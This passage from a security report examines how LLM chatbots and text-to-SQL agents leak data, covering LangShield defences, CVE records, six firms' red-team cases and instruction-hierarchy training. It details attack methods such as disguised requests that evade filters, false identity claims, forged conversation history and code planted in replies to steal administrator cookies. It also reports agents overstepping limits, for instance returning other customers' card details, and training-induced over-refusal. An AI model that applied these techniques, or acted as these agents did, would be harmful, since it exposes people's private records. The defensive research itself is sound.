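All these models are now obsolete, and their success rates are little evidence of how often a current model would accept a false claim to be user 2. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, found that susceptibility still varied substantially among seven models. They tested a related attack, in which someone persuades a chatbot to make its server send web requests for them, but did not test SQL queries. Ye and colleagues' 2026 work on role confusion gives some reason to think that the underlying weakness remains, since the models they studied still treated text according to how it sounded, even when that conflicted with its label.

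Weaknesses in the set-up around the model can remain when the model changes. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian argue that in these attacks the model usually passes the attacker's influence to a component that trusts its output, rather than creating the vulnerability itself. If a framework runs every query through a login with full privileges, a better model makes a breach less likely but still possible.

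Pedro and colleagues took five applications from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, to see whether real software had the same flaws. They ran copies on their own machines because attacking live services would have been unethical. They hired two security analysts, trained them on the job board, and gave each up to three hours per application.

The analysts tried 23 combinations of application, model and attack, and succeeded in 22. They failed only when they tried to plant a multi-step attack in an application that kept crashing with GPT-3.5.

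Some attacks were missing from the 23 because an application's design ruled them out. Dataherald's code blocked any query that would change the database. Na2SQL ran exactly one query per question, which prevented the multi-step attack. These two restrictions were more reliable than anything the researchers had written into a prompt, but both applications were still vulnerable to planted text that falsified an answer.

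The read-restriction attack was also missing, because none of the five applications had a rule about whose data a user could read. The finding about user 2 therefore comes only from the researchers' own job board. Without such a rule, a user of any of the five applications could ask for any record that the application's login could read. This would be harmless if everyone with access to the chatbot was entitled to the whole database, but not in a service for customers.

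The researchers also tried to automate the attacks by training a small open model, Mistral 7B, on the prompts they had collected for the job board, including reworded versions and some promising failures. With up to 40 attempts at each of the 23 cases, the model succeeded in nine of the 11 that used GPT-3.5 but only two of the 12 that used GPT-4. It was worse than the analysts, but an attacker could run it against many applications at almost no cost. A developer could also use it to test a chatbot before release.

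### LangShield's four defences

Pedro and colleagues built LangShield, a set of extensions to LangChain. Two of its defences inspect or change the query before it reaches the database, one is meant to make the query unnecessary, and one checks the results for planted instructions.

The simplest defense is a filter that allows only SELECT statements, which read data. It takes 0.7 milliseconds on average. The filter stopped the attempts to delete tables or change records, including the one to replace a victim's email address. It can't stop someone from copying the users table, because that is also done with a SELECT statement.

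For this, LangShield rewrites the query. The developer lists the sensitive tables in a configuration file, with a condition for each. Suppose user 5 has signed in and the model writes a query for everyone's email address:

```sql
SELECT email FROM users;
```

LangShield replaces the name of the table with a smaller query of its own:

```sql
SELECT email FROM (
    SELECT * FROM users WHERE user_id = 5
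) AS users_alias;
```

The part in brackets selects user 5's row, and the rest of the query can read only that row. The query therefore returns only the email address of the person asking.

The same change defeats the false claim to be user 2. The model may still accept the claim and write a query for user 2, but after rewriting it would look like this:

```sql
SELECT email FROM (
    SELECT * FROM users WHERE user_id = 5
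) AS users_alias
WHERE user_id = 2;
```

No row can belong to both users, so the database returns nothing and the model has no address to disclose. The application supplies the same number as before, but now adds it after the model has written the query, so the user's words cannot affect it.

Rewriting takes 1.87 milliseconds on average. It has much the same effect as row-level security, but it works in the framework, so it can protect a chatbot that uses one login for all its customers. Rewriting doesn't protect a sensitive table that the developer forgets to list in the configuration file, and the program that analyses the query has to recognise every way a query can refer to a table.

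The third defence loads the user's own data into the prompt before the conversation starts, so that the model can answer without a query. This suits a short customer profile better than ten years of orders, since longer prompts cost more and take longer to process. The researchers rate it as highly effective against the attacks on other people's data. But LangShield still lets the model query the database if it judges the preloaded data insufficient, so a developer who wants to be sure must also remove its access to the table. Pedro and colleagues similarly advise keeping sensitive information in tables or databases that the model cannot reach.

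None of these three defences can stop planted text from falsifying an answer, because the query in that attack is legitimate. LangShield's fourth defence is therefore a second model, the guard, which has no access to the database. It reads the query's results before the main model does and halts the process if they seem to contain instructions.

The researchers tested three versions of the guard on 60 malicious prompts that their analysts had written. With GPT-3.5, the guard caught 55 percent when given only the query results, 88 percent when also given the user's question, and all 60 when it first had to write a sentence about the results. With GPT-4, the same three versions caught 98, 95 and 93 percent. Rebuff, an existing tool for detecting prompt injection, caught 78 percent with GPT-3.5 and 80 percent with GPT-4. The best version of the guard raised no false alarms on 150 harmless results,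 but GPT-4 had generated these, and real company data would be more varied.

In a larger test on 1,120 malicious prompts, the guard caught 99.55 percent and missed about five. Many of those prompts were reworded versions of the analysts' originals, and nobody had written them to get past this guard. The researchers acknowledge that a targeted attack might get past it. An attacker could also plant text in as many job advertisements as the site will accept.

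The guard is also by far the slowest defence. To speed it up, the researchers put a small, fast classifier in front of it, so the larger model examined only what the classifier let through. This cut the total time for their test from 147.30 to 64.15 seconds. They give the average as 0.43 seconds per check, but 64.15 seconds divided by the test's 60 prompts is about 1.07 seconds. The lower figure would be right for 150 samples, the number of harmless results in the other test, but either delay would be tolerable in a chat.

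Together the four defences stopped all seven attacks, but they are not equally strong. Filtering and rewriting apply the same rule to every query, while the guard relies on a model's judgment, which an attacker might be able to manipulate if a different model were used.

In place of the filter, the preprint's list proposed restricting the login's permissions in the database. Pedro and colleagues left this out of LangShield because a developer has to do it in the database, not in the framework, but they still recommend it. With a read-only login, the database blocks a deletion even if the filter misses it.

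*Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), a survey published in November, still lists malicious queries and planted instructions among the threats to these systems. It recommends parameterised queries, read-only execution and checks on the model's output. Read-only execution prevents damage to the data but not theft, so a company that takes only this precaution still relies on the prompt to protect its customers' privacy.

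Pedro and colleagues' first recommendation goes further than any part of LangShield. They say that, where possible, developers should not let the model write SQL at all, and should instead give it parameterised queries or fixed functions to choose from. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (2025) objects that such designs require developers to predict all the data that future tasks will need. A customer service chatbot would lose little because it repeatedly answers a few kinds of question, but an analyst's assistant would lose much of its usefulness. For that case, later designs restrict the model's queries without fixing them all in advance.

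### Vulnerabilities on record in the frameworks

Publicly reported software flaws receive a CVE number, and the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) describes them and usually scores their severity from 0 to 10. *Words Become SQL* cites three CVE numbers as evidence that frameworks have run model-written SQL with little filtering. The records support the general point, but one number is wrong and the other two refer to flaws in components that Pedro and colleagues did not test.

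The first number in the article, CVE-2024-36189, is almost certainly a mistake for CVE-2023-36189, which differs by one digit. Tenable's *Adobe Experience Manager 6.5.0 < 6.5.21 Multiple Vulnerabilities (APSB24-28)* lists CVE-2024-36189 as a flaw in Adobe's software for managing websites, which is unrelated to language models. According to NVD's *CVE-2023-36189*, versions of LangChain before 0.0.247 allowed a remote attacker to obtain sensitive information through SQLDatabaseChain, the SQL chain from the job board experiment.

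NVD scores the flaw at 7.5, assuming that an attacker can read data but not alter it. The preprint's attacks on the same component also deleted a table and changed records, so the score seems too low for an application whose login permits such changes. Upgrading LangChain did not solve the problem. The preprint used version 0.0.189, which is listed as vulnerable, but all seven attacks succeeded at the same rates when the conference paper used the later version 0.1.0.

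LlamaIndex also has a vulnerability record, which the article does not cite. NVD's *CVE-2024-23751* (2024) describes SQL injection through several of LlamaIndex's text-to-SQL components in versions up to 0.9.34, and gives the example of a plain-English request that deletes a school's student records. INCIBE's *CVE-2024-23751* (2024), the entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists a severity of 9.8. Pedro and colleagues reproduced their LangChain attacks on version 0.9.31, which is within the affected range.

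The article's second number, CVE-2024-8309, does refer to a LangChain flaw, but the flaw is in a component for graph databases, which store records as a network of nodes and links and have their own query language. According to NVD's *CVE-2024-8309*, an attacker could use prompt injection to extract data, delete all of it, or reach the data of other organisations that share the system. NVD scores the flaw at 9.8, while huntr.dev, the platform that registered it, scores it at 4.9.

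Red Hat, which distributes open-source software to businesses, rates the impact as low in *CVE-2024-8309*. It reasons that LangChain's documentation already tells developers to set up access control for this component, and that an attacker needs an application that accepts input from users. The second reason offers little comfort, because chatbots are built to accept input from users. The first is fairer to LangChain, whose developers cannot know which customer may see which record in someone else's application. But the warning protects nobody if the developer does not act on it, and the default set-up works in a demonstration without any access control.

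NVD's *CVE-2025-67509* describes a flawed query filter in Neuron, a framework for building agents in the programming language PHP. A supposedly read-only tool checked that each query began with a permitted word such as SELECT and contained no forbidden words. But in MySQL, the database the tool was meant for, a query that begins with SELECT can still write its results to a file on the server. The forbidden list did not include the words for doing this, so an attacker who influenced the agent through prompt injection could place files on the database server, possibly in a folder that website visitors could open. Neuron's developers fixed the tool in version 2.8.12.

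The attack worked only if the database login also had permission to write files, which a tool for reading records does not need. An administrator who followed the rule of least privilege would have been protected from this attack even before anyone discovered the flaw.

These records document weaknesses rather than thefts. *Words Become SQL* acknowledges that public reports of customer databases destroyed this way remain rare, and suggests this is because companies disclose little and the technology is still fairly new. A theft by the same method would be harder to notice than a missing table, because the data would still be there.

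## Chatbots in production that handed over records on request (2023 to 2026)

Between 2023 and 2026, six security firms published detailed accounts of chatbots that gave the firms' testers data or access they should not have had. In most of the six cases, the testers got records by asking for them. Four of the chatbots belonged to the firms' clients. The other two were test systems with invented records, but they show what the same design would allow in a real company.

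### Nvidia's guardrail software (2023)

In April 2023 the chipmaker Nvidia released NeMo Guardrails, free software for keeping a chatbot within limits set by its developer. Robust Intelligence, a San Francisco company with a competing product, tested it that May. According to the company's *NeMo Guardrails Early Look* (2023), the software was only at version 0.1.0, and Nvidia had warned that its examples were not ready-made safety features.

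In a test on private data, the testers gave a chatbot a made-up table of employees. One column held a stand-in for US social security numbers, labelled "IIP" so that the model would not refuse because it recognised the numbers as private. NeMo Guardrails had no filter for personal data, so the testers wrote one and improved it twice.

The first version blocked any answer containing the label. It stopped simple questions, but not a request to change some of the label's letters. The Financial Times article *Nvidia's AI software tricked into leaking data* (2023) mentions an instruction to replace I with J, which would have turned the label into "JJP". The testers then made the filter look for nine-digit numbers in the right format. A disguised request got past that, though some of the digits were wrong and others belonged to a different employee. Finally, they had a model judge whether each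 answer revealed anything about the numbers. It missed an answer that correctly gave the last four digits of one employee's number.

Robust Intelligence admits that its testers were new to the software and that a better filter was possible. But no filter can catch every disguise, since an attacker can ask for a number in Roman numerals or with a word between the digits. The firm expected the problem to get worse as models improved, because a better model would follow the disguising instructions more accurately. The system also didn't check access, so the model could read every employee's row no matter who was asking. The firm advised removing private data from the chatbot's reach and not relying on a filter at all.

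Nvidia told the firm that it had fixed one of the underlying causes. Jonathan Cohen, a vice-president at Nvidia, called the software a "starting point" and told the Financial Times that the company had received no other reports of misbehaviour. Later retellings exaggerated the incident. A law firm's note, Technology Law's *AI Software Manipulated into Leaking Sensitive Data*, describes Nvidia's platform revealing personal information from a database but does not mention that the employees were invented.

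### An employee database behind an open login (2024)

Synack sends freelance testers to look for flaws in its clients' systems. In *Dumping a Database with an AI Chatbot*, Pandya (2024), one of these testers, describes finding a login page on a client's server. Entering any text as the username was enough to log in and reach a chatbot.

Pandya asked the chatbot what it could do, and it replied that it could look up employee data and run SQL queries. When asked how many departments there were, it queried the database to answer. Pandya then typed a query for ten rows of the department table, and the chatbot ran it as written. Pandya next asked for a list of tables and found one called `person`, then took ten rows from it as proof and reported the flaw.

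The chatbot also disclosed the name of its database login, `postgres`, the usual name for a PostgreSQL superuser. Row-level security would not have helped, because superusers bypass it. Pandya later found that the same login could list and read files on the server.

In the job board experiment, the attacker had to make up a role or identity to get past the rules in the prompt. Pandya reports no such rules. The login page did not establish who visitors were, no software limited what they could query, and the service account had far more rights than it needed to look up employees. Synack accepted the report quickly and paid a reward, but the article does not describe what the client did.

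### A support bot with administrative access (2025)

AppSec Labs' *The Chatbot That Called Our Admin API*, first posted in September 2025, describes a client's large customer support system. Most such systems limit the model to fixed functions, like the shop's `get_order`. This one let the model write complete web requests to the client's internal systems, and the server carried them out.

When a tester asked for their own account details, the model wrote a request containing the tester's customer number, and the server returned the correct details. The tester then asked for the same details again and, in the same message, for an internal request that would return the full list of users. The model wrote two requests, the second to an address for administrators that exported every user's data. The server carried out both.

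The testers also gave the model the address of an internal payments system, and the server tried to fetch the records. AppSec Labs does not report whether the attempt succeeded. The article also describes a hypothetical attack that gains full control of the company's cloud systems within minutes, which the test did not demonstrate.

The server should have checked whether the signed-in customer was allowed to use an administrator's address. Web developers routinely add this check to public sites, where anyone can type an address into a browser. The developers here may have thought it unnecessary for requests from the company's own chatbot, although customers in effect controlled those requests. The article includes no response from the client.

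### A travel agent with invented customers (2025)

Microsoft Copilot Studio lets employees build agents without writing code. The security company Tenable used it to build a travel-booking agent for an experiment, which the company describes in *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025). The agent could create, read and update reservations in a file of invented customers, including their card details. According to SecurityBrief US, Tenable instructed it to verify a customer's identity before sharing information or changing a booking.

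When the researchers asked the agent which tools it had, it refused to say. They then repeated the question in a form that resembled the agent's own instructions, a known type of prompt injection, and the agent listed all its tools.

Getting other customers' card details was easier. The researchers asked for reservations 23 to 25, and the agent returned all three with the card information. Tenable calls this a straightforward prompt with "no tricks, no hacks". The researchers had tried to limit the agent to one reservation at a time by giving it an action that fetches a single record, but the agent ran the action three times. Even if the limit had worked, a customer could have asked for someone else's reservation, because the action did not check whose it was.

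The researchers also changed the price of a trip from $1,000 to $0, using a prompt that Tenable classes as an injection. The agent needed permission to update reservations so that customers could change their dates or the number of guests, and that permission also covered the price. Tenable recommends restricting write access to the fields that customers need to change, even if the company has to split up its data. Tenable owned the test system, so no outside company had anything to repair. The article includes no comment from Microsoft.

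### A hundred customer rows (2026)

Black Lantern Security monitors its clients' internet-facing systems for new weaknesses. Its *Artificial Foolishness* (2026) describes a chatbot the company found during a routine scan. A client was still developing the chatbot and had left it open to the internet. The site signed every visitor in as an administrator, probably to save the developers time, and showed them a record of past chats.

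The tester spent an hour on prompt injection. In all the article's examples, the tester tried to get the system prompt, by asking in Spanish, making the request part of a short story and encoding it. The chatbot recognised each attempt and refused. It also refused to reveal the server's settings or run commands on the server.

The chatbot readily explained how it worked. It turned users' questions into SQL and passed the queries to other agents, which ran them on the database. It showed the tester these queries and a full list of the available tables. When the tester asked for everything in a table of customers, the chatbot replied that the table was too large to display and offered the first 100 rows. The tester accepted and received what the article calls highly sensitive and obviously valid customer data. The client took the site down before the end of the working day.

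The model had followed its rules throughout, but those rules protected the system prompt and the server and apparently did not cover the customer table. A rule limiting customer data to administrators would not have helped, because the site had already made the tester an administrator without a login check. The developers could have limited the damage by filling the unfinished system with invented customers.

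### From a chatbot's reply to an administrator's account (2026)

In the last case, a four-step attack that started from an ordinary user account gained control of the whole platform. Quarkslab found the flaws in a client's production system and reproduced them in a mock medical assistant for an article whose sample data dates from May 2026.

1. The attacker asks the chatbot a question and tells it to include a certain piece of code in the reply. The website displays the reply without making the code harmless, so the code runs in the browser of anyone who views the conversation.
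2. The attacker sends the address of the conversation to an administrator. The site has no button for sharing conversations, but each one has a predictable address, and the server shows it to any signed-in user without checking who owns it.
3. The administrator opens the link. The code reads the administrator's session cookie, the token that keeps a user signed in, because the site has not shielded the cookie from code on the page.
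4. The code sends the cookie to the attacker, who uses it to enter the site as the administrator.

The attack required deceiving both the model and an administrator, who had to open the link. The testers also found a way to put a summary of a patient's medical data into the address of an image, which would have sent the summary to an attacker's server. This attack also would have required a victim to enter the attacker's prompt.

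Limiting the chatbot's access to data would not have stopped the account takeover, because the attacker only needed it to repeat some text and got the administrator's rights from the cookie. Quarkslab therefore mainly recommended treating the model's output as untrusted and making any code in it harmless before display. Checking who owned each conversation would also have stopped the attack. The article does not say whether the client made these changes.

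### How often testers needed a jailbreak

Even Tenable's request for three reservations was technically a jailbreak, because the agent's instructions required an identity check, but nobody had tried to talk the agent out of that rule. For a developer deciding what to fix, whether the attacker had to craft a message to get past a defence is more useful to know than whether the attack counts as a jailbreak.

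| Case | System and data | What the testers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Robust Intelligence, 2023 | Test system, invented employees | Disguised requests to get past a filter |
| Synack, 2024 | Client's system, employee data | An ordinary request |
| AppSec Labs, 2025 | Client's system, customer data | An ordinary request, added to another |
| Tenable, 2025 | Test system, invented customers | An ordinary request for the card details; injection for the list of tools and the free trip |
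| Black Lantern Security, 2026 | Client's unfinished system, customer data | An ordinary request, after injection had failed |
| Quarkslab, 2026 | Client's production system | A message that planted code in the reply, and an administrator who opened a link |

Four of the six firms obtained records with ordinary requests. A model that followed instructions more reliably might have protected Tenable's fictional customers, though it would still have needed a sound way to verify identity. It would probably not have helped in the Synack, AppSec Labs and Black Lantern cases, because none of those accounts mentions a rule against the request that worked.

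Guidance for developers that concentrates on attacks can overlook users who simply ask for someone else's records. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) warns that a user of a furniture shop's chatbot could inject a prompt to return another customer's order. It suggests asking for the user's credentials before such an action, or preventing the model from reaching other customers' data throughout the session. The second measure works just as well when a customer asks for the data without injecting a prompt.

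### Excessive agency

Black Lantern Security reported its finding to the client as "excessive agency", a category in OWASP's list of security risks for models that have more access or autonomy than their tasks need. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* divides the causes into excessive functionality, permissions and autonomy.

A chatbot has excessive functionality if its tools can do things its job does not involve. AppSec Labs' client is an example, because a support bot that looks up account details does not need to write arbitrary web requests. Excessive permissions are rights that a tool does not need in the systems it connects to, such as the right to change prices in Tenable's experiment. OWASP also gives the example of a tool that reads one user's documents through an account with access to everyone's, which is the service account problem again. Excessive autonomy means the model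 can take a serious step without anyone's approval. Tenable's agent, for example, could reduce a price to zero without staff approval.

The category does not fit every case well. OWASP's definition refers to a model that malfunctions, for whatever reason, but Black Lantern's chatbot was working as intended. A tool for analysing company data may also need to read whole tables. If so, its access was not excessive for the analysts it was meant for, and the fault was that the site let a stranger use it. OWASP's advice to check permissions in the connected systems works only if those systems can identify the user.

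Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third in the 2026 edition of OWASP's list of the top LLM risks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). Earlier editions relied on practitioners' judgment, but the new one also used records of real incidents (OWASP, 2026). Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that OWASP collected 7,714 of these records from public vulnerability databases and could classify 6,639. The practitioners' vote counted for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one-quarter, and excessive agency placed high in both.

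Practitioners voted prompt injection the greatest risk, and it kept first place, but it would not have made the top ten on the number of incidents alone. OWASP suggests that companies work hard to prevent injection, so fewer successful attacks are recorded in a public database. This is plausible, and Black Lantern's hour of failed attempts is a small example of such a defence working. Another possible reason is that attackers seldom need injection when a chatbot will give them the data on request.

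The incident counts cannot show which explanation is right. One incident can involve both problems, if an attacker uses an injected prompt to exploit a permission that the chatbot should not have had, and the total for each category then depends on how someone classified it. Vulnerability databases also mostly list flaws in widely used software, so they seldom include mistakes in one company's own chatbot, like those that Synack and Black Lantern found.

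### Limits of the published cases

All six firms sell security testing or security products, so they benefit if readers conclude that chatbots are dangerous. Their accounts may still be accurate, but outsiders cannot check the four that involve clients because the firms do not name the clients. The accounts also omit many details that would help readers judge how serious the flaws were, such as each chatbot's full instructions and whether anyone had exploited the flaw before.

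Firms also seldom publish articles about chatbots they failed to break into. Black Lantern's failed injections became public only because an ordinary request then worked. The cases prove that a chatbot can hand over records without a jailbreak, but the proportion, four out of six, can't be used to estimate how common this is among chatbots in general.

Bug bounties, which companies pay for reports of flaws, are slightly better evidence because the system's owner has to accept the report. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire (2026), in *Hacking AI customer service agents*, report that De Ceukelaire's research earned over $50,000 in a few weekends. But Intigriti, which runs bounty programmes, published the article on its site, and many of the flaws described involve agents mistaking one person for another.

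*When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer and colleagues, 2025), a study from the University of California, Santa Barbara, examined 17 ready-made plugins that add a chatbot to a website. The researchers found them on 10,417 sites in data from August 2024, and on 17,474 by April 2025. Most of the sites belonged to smaller organisations, and the study excluded the more expensive customer service platforms that large companies use. Some of the chatbots had tools for looking up orders.

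Eight of the plugins, used by about 8,000 of the sites, had a flaw that made prompt injection easier. With each new message, the visitor's browser also sent the earlier conversation, and the plugin passed it to the model without checking that it was genuine. A visitor could therefore rewrite the chatbot's previous answers. In seven of the eight plugins, the visitor could also forge a message labeled as coming from the developer.

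In the researchers' controlled experiments, injected prompts got chatbots to do unrelated work, such as writing computer code, in 0 to 25 percent of cases when the labels were intact and in 25 to 100 percent when the plugin let the attacker misuse them. A strict system prompt could block the unrelated work, but it gave only limited protection against attempts to make the chatbot call a tool with details the attacker had chosen.

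Kaya and colleagues did not measure how many of the sites would give one customer another's records, so the frequency of such breaches remains unknown. They reported the forged-history flaw to the plugins' makers. The most widely used plugin no longer has it, while another still accepts forged messages but now logs a warning. Better models alone would not fix the flaw in the other plugins, because a model trained to prioritize the developer's messages will also prioritize messages that a visitor forges to look like the developer's.

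## Training models to tell whose instructions count (2024 to 2026)

Some chatbot plugins accepted forged developer messages, which were effective because model makers train their models to prioritize developers' instructions. OpenAI published the first method for this training in 2024, and by September 2026 the best models resisted nearly all the planted instructions in their makers' tests. But the training teaches a model to rank text by the channel it arrives through, which does not identify who sent it.

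### OpenAI's instruction hierarchy

Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, traced prompt injection, jailbreaks and leaked system prompts to one cause: models often gave text from users and third parties the same priority as the developer's instructions. They compared this to a computer that runs every program with full control of the machine. To fix this, they trained a model to give the system prompt the highest priority, followed by the user's message, the model's own earlier output, and finally text from tools, such as search results.

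A model that ignored everything below the system prompt would be useless, because customers couldn't ask it for anything. The researchers therefore distinguished instructions that fit the higher-ranking ones from instructions that conflict with them. A car sales chatbot, for example, should agree to speak Spanish but not to sell a car for $1. The model should ignore a conflicting instruction and continue with its task, or refuse if it can't continue.

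The researchers taught this with examples, many of them written by other models. For compatible instructions, another model wrote a request with several parts, such as "write a 20-line poem in Spanish", and split it up, so that one part might go in the system prompt and another in the user's message. The researchers trained the model to answer as if the developer had made the whole request.

For conflicting instructions, the researchers had a model invent a developer's rule, such as never giving legal advice, and a user's message that tried to get around it. The correct answer was usually the one the target model would have given without seeing that message. To cover planted instructions, they trained an attacking model to insert text into search results and rewarded it for misleading the target model. They then trained the target model to answer as if the inserted text were missing. For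 simplicity, they treated every instruction found in a tool's output as conflicting.

They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on these examples and compared it with a version trained similarly but without them. Resistance improved on all the main tests, by as much as 63 percent for attempts to extract the system prompt. The researchers had deliberately left some kinds of attack out of the training, including jailbreaks and attempts to extract a password from the system prompt. Resistance to these rose by up to 34 percent, which suggests that the model had learned something more general than how to resist the attacks in its training. Describing the ranking in the system prompt, without the training, worked much less well.

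The training also made the model refuse more harmless requests that looked like attacks, and more innocent questions about its system prompt. Wallace and colleagues expected powerful attacks to still succeed.

### What later training added

Training of this kind is now normal. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) adds that models also learn the ranking from ordinary training data, because the model follows the system prompt in most recorded conversations. Researchers have also refined the ranking. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five levels, while earlier published methods used at most four, and treats overriding a higher level as a more serious violation.

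OpenAI trains its later models against an automated attacker called GPT-Red, which keeps producing new attacks. In an August 2026 update, GPT-5.6 Sol failed against about 0.05 percent of GPT-Red's direct injections and 3.77 percent of its indirect ones, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. For the next model, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives failure rates of 0.01 percent for direct injections and 0.21 percent for indirect ones, the latter about one-eighteenth of the earlier rate.

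These figures are probably somewhat too favorable, because OpenAI uses GPT-Red both to train the models and to test them. Attacks from outside the company, discussed below, succeeded more often.

### Channels and people

The hierarchy has one level for users. In the shop, a customer, a thief with the customer's phone and a manager working from home all type into the same chat window, and the application labels all of it as user text. If one of them claims to be an administrator, the label is the same whether or not the claim is true.

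In one of Wallace and colleagues' examples, the system prompt contained a password and an instruction never to reveal it. The user's message included a fake system note about an "authorized user". The ordinary model revealed the password, and the model trained on the hierarchy refused. Because the rule had no exceptions, the trained model could refuse without determining whether the user was authorised. The example therefore doesn't show that training can deal with false claims.

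Most rules about customer data have exceptions. The shop's system prompt might let administrators look up any order, for example. A customer who falsely claims to be an administrator is then claiming to meet a condition in the developer's instructions, which doesn't contradict them. A model could rank every instruction correctly and still reveal another customer's order, much as the job board's chatbot looked up user 2 for an attacker who claimed to be that user.

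Resistance to injection and resistance to false claims of authorisation do not always improve together. Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes this model as the company's most robust so far on an outside test of indirect injection. In a separate audit, it was somewhat more likely than the earlier Claude Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it could not verify.

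A model can't verify who a user is, but the application can check a password and write the confirmed identity into the system prompt, where the user can't edit it. This works only if the application labels its text correctly. *When Context Gets Root* explains that a model trained to trust a label gives more influence to any text that appears under it.

### Database roles stated in the prompt

A model that knows who is asking must still apply the rules correctly. Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025) tested this without an attacker in *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, truthfully stating each user's identity and permissions in the prompt.

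They started from two public collections of databases, Spider and BIRD, which pair English questions with correct SQL queries. For each of the 233 databases, they created four roles. The first could read everything, the second only some of the tables, and the third only certain columns of every table. The fourth could read a few tables with nothing sensitive in them. The model had to write a query if the role could read everything the question needed, and refuse otherwise.

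The researchers compared three designs on small or inexpensive models: GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. In the first design, one model decided whether to allow the request and wrote the query. In the second, one model wrote the query and another checked it against the permissions. For the third, they trained Llama and Mistral on examples of permitted and forbidden requests.

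In one example, a user with access to employees' names and departments, but not their salaries, asked for average salaries. The single model wrote the query anyway, while the checking model detected the salary column and refused.

The checker generally helped. On the researchers' score for correct refusals, where 1 is perfect, single models scored between 0.55 and 0.83 when the prompt contained no worked examples. With a checker, scores ranged from 0.82 to 0.88. The trained version of Mistral scored 0.93 on Spider, the source of its training examples, but only 0.66 on BIRD.

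Longer permission lists made matters worse. This table shows how often each design allowed a request on BIRD that it should have refused:

| Design | Short list (about 2,700 characters) | Medium list (about 8,000) | Long list (about 22,700) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One GPT model, with worked examples | 12.8% | 22.8% | 19.2% |
| One GPT model writes, another checks | 5.5% | 17.3% | 33.0% |
| Mistral trained on permissions | 8.0% | 20.0% | 40.0% |

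The checker was the safest design when the lists were short, but it let through a third of the forbidden requests when they were long. Smaller models sometimes began with a refusal and then wrote some or all of the query anyway.

Current models are much more capable and would probably make fewer of these errors. But the task hardly needs a model. An ordinary program marked the answers by comparing the tables and columns each question required with the role's permissions. The BIRD permissions were written as the commands a PostgreSQL database uses to grant access, so a database that knew the user's role could have enforced them.

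Klisura and colleagues conclude that a system needs both a permission-aware model and an external check. The model can explain a refusal or suggest a question the user is allowed to ask, while code outside the model controls what the database returns.

### Passwords and other personal data

Training can also teach a model that some kinds of data are sensitive. Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents*, measured how well this protected the customer of a fictitious bank. They used the 16 banking tasks in AgentDojo, a standard test of agents under attack. These tasks include making payments and summarising statements.

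The attacker in this test could plant text in the data the agent read during a task. In that text, the attacker posed as the customer and urgently asked the agent to email personal details to the attacker. The researchers tried four versions of the request: one for only the password, one for other details such as the account balance and address, and two for the password along with one or two other details.

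The tests covered Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B and Llama 4 17B. Averaged over the four versions, the attacks succeeded about 20 percent of the time on most of the models and 40 percent on Llama 4. When the planted text asked only for the password, the attack failed every time on every model except Llama 4. When it asked for other data but not the password, the attack succeeded 93 percent of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 55 percent on Llama 4.

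When a request asked for both the balance and the password, some models gave out the balance and withheld the password. But asking for several things at once could make a leak more likely. When the request asked for one other detail besides the password, GPT-3.5 Turbo leaked the password in 18.75 percent of cases and Llama 4 in 12.5 percent. With two other details, most of the models leaked the password at least occasionally.

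The researchers attribute the caution about passwords to safety training, which works best for requests that a model should refuse no matter who makes them. But a bank's assistant often has good reasons to send an address or a balance, and the planted message lied about who would receive it.

The attacks also worked best on tasks that resembled them, such as extracting data for the customer. On GPT-4o, some of AgentDojo's defences stopped every attack in the original 16 tasks. When the researchers extended the test to 48 tasks, the attacks succeeded about 15 percent of the time on average, and none of the defences prevented every leak.

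These models are now old, and the study assumed an attacker who knew a lot about the system, so the 20 percent figure is useful mainly as a baseline for judging later progress.

### Injection rates in September 2026

The most comparable recent figures come from a test by the security company Gray Swan. People compete in its public contests to plant instructions that make an agent do something harmful, such as sending out private data or making a payment (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026, describe one contest). Gray Swan then collects attacks that worked on several models and tries them on new ones. Anthropic and OpenAI both published results in September 2026.

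| Model | Test | Attacks that succeeded | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Gray Swan, 1,804 attacks | 0.1% on one attempt, 1.0% within 15 | General safety filters on, injection safeguards off |
| Claude Opus 5 | Same | 0.4% on one attempt, 4.8% within 15 | Same |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Same | 9.2% within 15 | Google's public service, as Anthropic understands it |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan, 1,810 attacks | 8.5% within 15 | OpenAI's safeguards on |
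| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's GPT-Red, indirect | 0.21% per attack | Internal test |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's GPT-Red, direct | 0.01% per attack | Internal test |

"Within 15" means the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds, averaged over the test's scenarios. Anthropic reports that most other developers' models scored between 24 and 53 percent on this measure. OpenAI reports 27.0 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, so Astra was a large improvement. According to VentureBeat, Google's model card for Gemini 3 gave only improvements over earlier models, so the figure for Gemini comes from a competitor. Newer models have since appeared, including Fable 5.2, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed in November in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

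Differences between the set-ups affect the comparison. In 23 percent of the runs with Fable 5.1, a general safety filter passed the work to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. This seems to have made no difference, because the attacks succeeded at similarly low rates on both models.

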